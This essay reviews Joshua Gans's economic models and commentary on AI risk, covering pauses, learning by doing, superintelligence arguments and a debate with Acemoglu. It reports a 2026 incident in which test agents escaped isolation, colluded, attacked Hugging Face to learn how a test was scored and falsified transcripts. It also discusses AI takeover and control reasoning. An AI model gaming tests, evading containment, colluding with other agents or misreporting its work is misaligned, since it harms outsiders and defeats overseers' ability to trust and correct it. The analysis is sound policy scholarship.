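| **Harms come to light during a wait** | Adopt now: 1.0; wait: 0.8 | Adopt now: 0.4; wait: 0.8 |
| **Harms come to light only in use** | Adopt now: 1.0; wait: 0.2 | Adopt now: 0.4; wait: 0.2 |

Delaying adoption is better only if adoption is irreversible and society can learn about the harms without adopting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume both. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, says that the case for a pause depends on society learning during it.

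Learning by doing can justify adopting an AI that would not otherwise be worth the risk. In the example, adoption without learning is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. That threshold rises to 40% if society can learn from using the AI and then withdraw it, because the first period of use also provides information.

When adoption is irreversible, the planner has reason to hold back part of it. If harms come to light only in use, the best choice in the example is to adopt at two-thirds of the full rate, which has a value of 0.47. A pause does better than that if it has more than a 44% chance of exposing a real harm. The disagreement is therefore partly about how good the lab is at exposing harms, which neither model determines.

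Gans gives reasons to doubt that lab testing works well when AI interacts with human behaviour. Testing before sale works for drugs and building materials, but a lab can't easily show what happens to education once every student has a chatbot, because students and teachers will change what they do. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have much broader effects once deployed. Gans still thinks better lab testing is worth pursuing, since it may be the cheapest way to learn about AI's effects.

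He also looks at policies that reduce the damage, such as cybersecurity and social insurance. These policies make learning by doing less valuable when adoption is reversible. If they halved the harm in the example to 2, the value of learning by doing would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

### Small experiments in place of a pause

Gans (2024) presented a version of this to a general audience in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, on the commentary site Project Syndicate. He accepts that a pause "may indeed be advisable" but wants fears of AI to rest on more than speculation. Some harms, such as deepfakes and surveillance, are already identifiable, and governments can regulate or ban them as they banned leaded petrol. Others are unforeseeable and hard to undo. For these, Gans recommends small-scale experiments that could reveal harm early enough to limit the damage, along with continual research and reforms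 that make adoption easier to reverse.

This is more cautious than the formal paper and doesn't fit perfectly with it. In the reversible version of the model, the planner should adopt either fully or not at all, and small trials provide little information. A trial at a tenth of full adoption has only a 10% chance of revealing a real harm, and if it finds nothing, the estimated chance of harm falls only from 20% to about 18%. The case for small experiments depends on their being more informative than their size suggests. A well-designed trial might be, at least for harms that don't depend on scale. Gans's example of an unforeseen harm is the effect of social media on children, which he notes has no simple fix now that the platforms are everywhere.

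Later work gives experiments and gradual rollout a firmer basis. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox, then use any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that society learns both from using a technology and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how far a firm can scale up its technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. A firm that knows more than the regulator can scale up more slowly, and the cap works even if the firm cares too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since continued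 scaling has taught people a great deal.

### Harms that are irreversible the first time

In Gans's model, "irreversible" refers to the adoption of AI, not the damage. If society withdraws a harmful AI, the harm stops. Halving adoption halves the damage. Neither would be true if people lost control of a powerful AI.

Suppose instead that a harmful AI destroys 1,000 units of value the first time anyone uses it. A safe AI yields 2 over the two periods, so adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 0.2%. Learning by doing no longer raises that threshold, because the planner discovers that the AI is harmful only through the catastrophe, too late to avoid the loss. A small trial is worse than full adoption if it carries the same risk and brings smaller benefits.

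A short pause would not be enough either. If the initial chance of harm is 20%, a clean result would justify adoption in the second period only if the lab could catch a real danger more than 99.6% of the time. That suggests a long period of safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when to do it, comparing a pause now with a pause later, when stronger models might make the research more productive. In its model, postponing the pause is worthwhile only if stronger models do make the research more productive and what researchers learned early would have lost its value by then.

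Learning from use could still help if smaller failures came first, since people could respond before anything worse happened. But Gans's planner becomes more confident whenever no harm appears, which would be a mistake with an AI that behaved well until people depended on it.

Gans mostly sets such cases aside, arguing that fears of catastrophe concern AGI and not the prediction machines firms were then adopting. His argument is strongest for harms like misinformation and disruption to schools, which build up gradually and depend on how people respond. The two kinds of AI were harder to distinguish by 2026, when Gans said the evidence he had been waiting for had arrived.

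## How Gans's view of AI risk changed from 2023 to 2026

Gans has written about catastrophe more freely in his newsletter than in his models. In his newsletter posts between June 2023 and October 2026, he moved from reassurance to alarm, and then most of the way back toward reassurance.

### Three reasons not to worry

In June 2023 Gans attended the Munk debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark and the machine-learning scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, while Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that it doesn't. Gans sided firmly with LeCun and Mitchell both before and after the debate, but he thought all four speakers were too superficial to convince anyone. LeCun's advice to trust the engineers made him "very nervous" about more immediate problems than superintelligence. In *Why I am not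 worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, Gans grants that a superintelligence will emerge and gives three reasons for calm that he had not heard in the debate.

Gans first asks why the machine would bother to kill everyone. It would be hard, and people would be a bigger threat to a machine at war with them than to one that left them alone. People know what it takes to wipe out lesser species, "which is why we still have mosquitoes". Far more resources exist off Earth than on it, and a patient machine that doesn't yet know which of Earth's resources it will need has a reason not to wreck the planet. Gans allows that the machine might control people in some other way, but thinks they probably wouldn't notice.

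This argument deals better with the risk that a machine would hate people than with the risk that it would be indifferent to them. People have more often wiped out species by clearing forests for farmland than by setting out to exterminate them, and the paperclip scenario is roughly similar. A machine that starts on Earth would also have to build its first mines and rockets from the resources here, and it could still go after the rest of the universe later. Keeping its options open would protect whatever it might need, but that may not include eight billion people who are using land and energy. Unlike mosquitoes, people could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would threaten the first by the reasoning of Gans's own paperclip paper.

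Gans's next reason is a weaker version of that paper's argument. In Proposition 3, the AI never switches on a power specialist. In the 2023 post, a machine thinking of upgrading itself considers what the upgrade would do with its extra intelligence and whether it would become a competitor. The machine may decide not to upgrade, or it may first solve the problem of controlling the upgrade, which takes time. Gans concludes only that people will probably have some time to respond. This is easier to defend than permanent restraint because it holds even if the AI eventually learns to control its successors.

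However, it still assumes that the machine decides when to upgrade. At today's AI companies, people decide when to train the next model, and they don't need the current one's consent. The delay might also be short by human standards. A machine that did a year's worth of human research every day could spend a century's worth on checking its upgrade and finish in 100 days.

His last reason is the absence of aliens. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that a "great filter" stops civilisations before they spread through space. Gans points out that a civilisation destroyed by nuclear war or disease disappears, but one destroyed by a superintelligence leaves the superintelligence behind, and it would be better equipped to spread than any living thing. No such superintelligence has reached Earth, though there have been billions of years for one to do so.

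But if hostile and friendly superintelligences would both spread, an empty sky suggests that few civilisations ever built one. It isn't evidence of how many of those that did were killed by it. Gans acknowledges that no friendly ones are visible either, and suggests that they may prefer not to be noticed, but a hostile machine that feared rivals might prefer that too. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would be here to look if a superintelligence had taken Earth long ago. Gans describes the whole post as speculation.

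### Too valuable to threaten

In September 2025 Gans went to an NBER conference on the economics of transformative AI, where quite a few people thought there was a good chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Much of the discussion concerned a paper by the Stanford economist Chad Jones on how much to spend to reduce that risk. In Gans's summary, Jones noted that society gave up about 4% of GDP to limit Covid. If a life is valued at around $10 million, Jones's reasoning implies spending perhaps 5% of GDP to reduce existential risk from AI. Judy Chevalier, another economist, used what society spends on protection against asteroids to infer a value per life closer to $750,000. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person at the first value and $7,500 at the second.

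Gans responded that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. But he also saw this unwillingness to slow down as a reason for optimism. At the conference, he had heard the fear that a superintelligence would kill people because it thought they threatened its existence. Gans argued that people who won't even slow AI down are unlikely to destroy it, so a superintelligence would have this motive only if it were no longer economically valuable to people.

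That is a reasonable answer to the fear he was addressing, but it doesn't address the paperclip scenario, where the motive is resources. The AI in Gans's jungle economy is stronger than everyone and has nothing to fear, yet it takes everything, however much its victims value it. Being valuable to the AI might protect them, and Thompson's argument for restraint relies on this, but Gans gives no reason in his post to expect that they would be.

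The argument is incomplete even where fear is the motive. People value AI in general rather than any particular system. Companies replace models with better ones because AI is valuable, so a model that wanted to survive would have more to fear as AI became more valuable. People can also change their minds about a valuable technology when it frightens them. Eleven months after the conference, OpenAI paused training on its latest models.

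Gans ended the post by saying that the significant risks come earlier, once AI is strong enough for malicious people to do harm with it, and that these risks deserved more attention.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack software. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR had more than 70,000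 messages and files to review, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Four days after METR published its report, Gans (2026) explained in *It's worse* how it had changed his mind. He had been an optimist, with views close to those of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who equates slowing AI with murder because of the lives AI could save. He had doubted the paperclip scenario. He had also argued, against Acemoglu, for waiting until there was evidence of harm and then acting on it. He wrote that this argument obliged him to update when the evidence came, and added, "I think we are at that moment".

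Gans was most troubled that some agents had risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. He says that this "wasn't a gamble" but "a direct sacrifice", a passage Weiß (2026) quotes with approval in *Joshua Gans über den HuggingFace-Incident*. As far as anyone knows, the agents' payoffs included no altruism towards the group, and Gans doesn't think game theory explains what they did.

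METR's account partly explains the sacrifice. Some of the agents that took part believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose by helping. This doesn't explain why they helped at all.

Training may partly explain the agents' behaviour. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) notes that OpenAI's agents had already been communicating and hacking during training, before the July test, and that this had reinforced the behaviour. If agents that helped each other got better scores, training would have made them more helpful to each other, even though nobody had included altruism in the scoring. The payoffs that developers write down would then differ from those that best describe the agents' behaviour.

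It also matters whether an agent is trying to pass itself or to increase the total number of passes. Suppose an agent could give up its own 5% chance of passing to raise the chances of 700 others by one percentage point each. Helping makes it worse off if only its own result counts, but if all passes count equally, it gives up 0.05 of a pass on average and gains 7. Biologists use similar arithmetic to explain why bees die defending a hive full of relatives, so theorists have a starting point. But it is unclear which explanation is right, and Gans's underlying worry remains: the developers knew what they were rewarding and still didn't anticipate what the agents would do.

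Gans then worried that already deployed models, including open ones, could do everything described in METR's report. OpenAI's agents were only trying to protect themselves, whereas a criminal could direct agents to attack and give them better tools. Gans had raised this danger from malicious people in 2025, and the incident gave him a concrete example of what agents could do. He may be overstating what open models can do, since the agents in the incident included an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and persistence probably mattered in the attack.

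Gans inferred that people now need AI for defence and can't just turn it all off. "The only way out now is through", he wrote. In an open letter published shortly before, a group of AI companies had also called for giving defenders more AI. Gans observed that they didn't propose slowing down, although OpenAI seemed to be doing so. The incident exposed a weakness in relying on AI for defence. If agents readily help one another cheat on a test, a company can't assume that an AI guard will report other AIs. This is less of a problem when the guard faces a criminal's agents than when it watches the company's own.

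The incident also poses a problem for the policy of waiting for evidence. Gans's 2024 model had treated widespread adoption as the more realistic way to learn about harms, but this evidence came from a company's internal test, though one that harmed an outsider. The model also recommends holding back when adoption is irreversible, as it is if it is too late to turn AI off. Waiting and then acting works only if there is still something to do when the evidence arrives, and Gans says he had hoped for more options but events had moved too quickly.

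### Should the agents have feared one another?

In the paperclip model, an AI holds back because it has reason to fear other AIs. METR's findings suggest that hundreds of agents working together do not refute this model. An AI has a control problem in Gans's sense only if the other AI's interests differ from its own. METR says that the agents with impossible tasks had a "common objective", getting the scorer to pass them, and one agent's pass took nothing away from another's. The model predicts no conflict when agents share interests.

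It is less clear why the agents' interests were so well aligned. Garicano (2026), in *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization*, compares the test to an examination hall with thousands of students, each a copy of the same model in a locked booth. Copies could easily have the same goals, but METR reports that the agents ran on several models, so copying can't be the whole explanation. A similar task and similar training may have been enough. Fernández-Macías argues that the agents had no goals of their own and broke out of their containment to serve the one they had been assigned. If so, even agents running on different models had little to disagree about.

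A better test of Gans's premise would give the agents conflicting goals, for example by passing only the one with the highest score. It would support the premise if the agents then hid their results or sabotaged each other, and count against it if they still shared everything they found. Even then, the agents would have much less at stake than the AI in Proposition 3, which stands to lose everything.

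The incident poses a bigger problem for other parts of the model. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs, and he rules out coalitions. The July agents found others that were already running, and METR says that together they reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. Garicano describes a hierarchy with one agent as the boss. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and found that the recipients often delegated parts of their work to others. The group became more powerful without any member having to build a stronger AI and hope that it stayed loyal. Garicano concludes that aligning agents one at a time cannot align an organization.

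Gans's paperclip AI would also have been more careful, working out whether the other agents could harm it before joining them. METR reports that agents often expressed great excitement at finding each other. They may have recognised that they all wanted the same thing, or they may not have considered the risk. They were certainly not superintelligent in Gans's sense of foreseeing all the implications of their actions, since they went to great lengths to get around a check that OpenAI had never implemented. In the paperclip model, an AI without that foresight has no reason to hold back.

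### The exchange with Acemoglu

In early October 2026, Acemoglu posted seven daily questions about AI on Twitter, and Gans replied to each. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the questions and replies. Acemoglu first asked whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence".

Acemoglu thinks it is the latter. He points out that plants and insects pursue goals without supervision, but people generally use "intelligence" to mean something general-purpose and well adapted to its environment. So an agent can be relentless without being on its way to superintelligence. Acemoglu suspects that training taught the agents in the Hugging Face incident to satisfy metrics that nobody could fully specify, and that they did so. He calls such a system "a brittle house of cards" that will malfunction more often as people demand more from it. His remedy, in Gans's words,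 is "not guardrails in training but walls on use". He would restrict AI to safe domains and have people treat it more like a laboratory-made pathogen than an everyday tool.

Acemoglu also asks whose objectives AI should follow, since AI leaders have different interests from American workers or people in poor countries. Gans thinks science fiction missed this question. HAL had a mind of its own, whereas in machine learning a person always chooses the objective. The loss function, which scores a model's errors during training, reflects somebody's preferences, and the people who rate a model's answers add their own judgement. The choices of a few people in AI labs therefore affect everyone else, sometimes without anyone noticing. Gans mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its AI without a public convention. Gans's discussion partly answers Kasy's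 criticism that the textbook pays too little attention to whose objectives an AI pursues. In his second question, Acemoglu goes further and argues that if AI will change society as much as its makers say, democratic institutions should decide its direction.

Gans doesn't accept the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence. Bostrom's paperclip maker is both, because it is extremely capable and has a badly specified goal. This seems right. Whether AI systems will become more brittle or more capable is important for forecasting, but a capable system with the wrong goal would need containment at least as much as a brittle one.

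Gans opposes the walls because they would prevent much experimentation and leave the rest to a few. He says that if governments or the industry had built them earlier, most people wouldn't have heard of AI, let alone be using it. He admits he is biased, since a cautious regulator would put his company, All Day TA, on its forbidden list. He would rather deal with harms after they appear, and he is optimistic because people have learned to live with and manage other people despite their distortions.

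He had held much the same view before the incident. In July 2025, after the chatbot Grok produced pro-Nazi remarks, Gans compared AI developers to bad parents. He called pulling the product or putting up a barrier a lazy response, and recommended supervising AI over time in real social situations. All Day TA does a version of this by letting professors correct the answers its assistants give students.

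The comparison with people has limits. Societies can usually manage individuals because no individual is much stronger than everyone else, and because the threat of punishment deters many of them. Gans's jungle economy modelled what happens when one individual is much stronger than everyone else. Speed also limits the comparison, since the July agents began their attack on Hugging Face less than three days after the first message on the board where they organised it. Managing harms afterwards also requires finding out what happened, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

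In his October reply, Gans agrees with *It's worse* on one important point, that society should not respond by shutting AI away. His August worry about criminals even supports his case against Acemoglu, because restrictions on lawful uses won't stop someone who has downloaded an open model and ignores the law.

Gans's August and October positions are harder to reconcile on what to do about harm. In August he wrote that the time to act had come and that there were no good options. Six weeks later he was optimistic about managing harms as they arise because people already manage each other, but that was equally true in August. He was also alarmed in August because the agents' known payoffs didn't explain their behaviour, whereas in October he stressed that people choose an AI's objectives. Both can be true, but together they imply that choosing an AI's objectives gives people less control than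 one might hope.

Gans and Acemoglu may be closer on policy than the exchange suggests. In 2024 Gans recommended small experiments for harms that are hard to foresee and hard to undo. A regulator that opened domains to AI one at a time, as evidence came in, would be running a series of such experiments. The two economists would still disagree about who may experiment and whether a new use of AI should need permission before anyone has shown it does harm.
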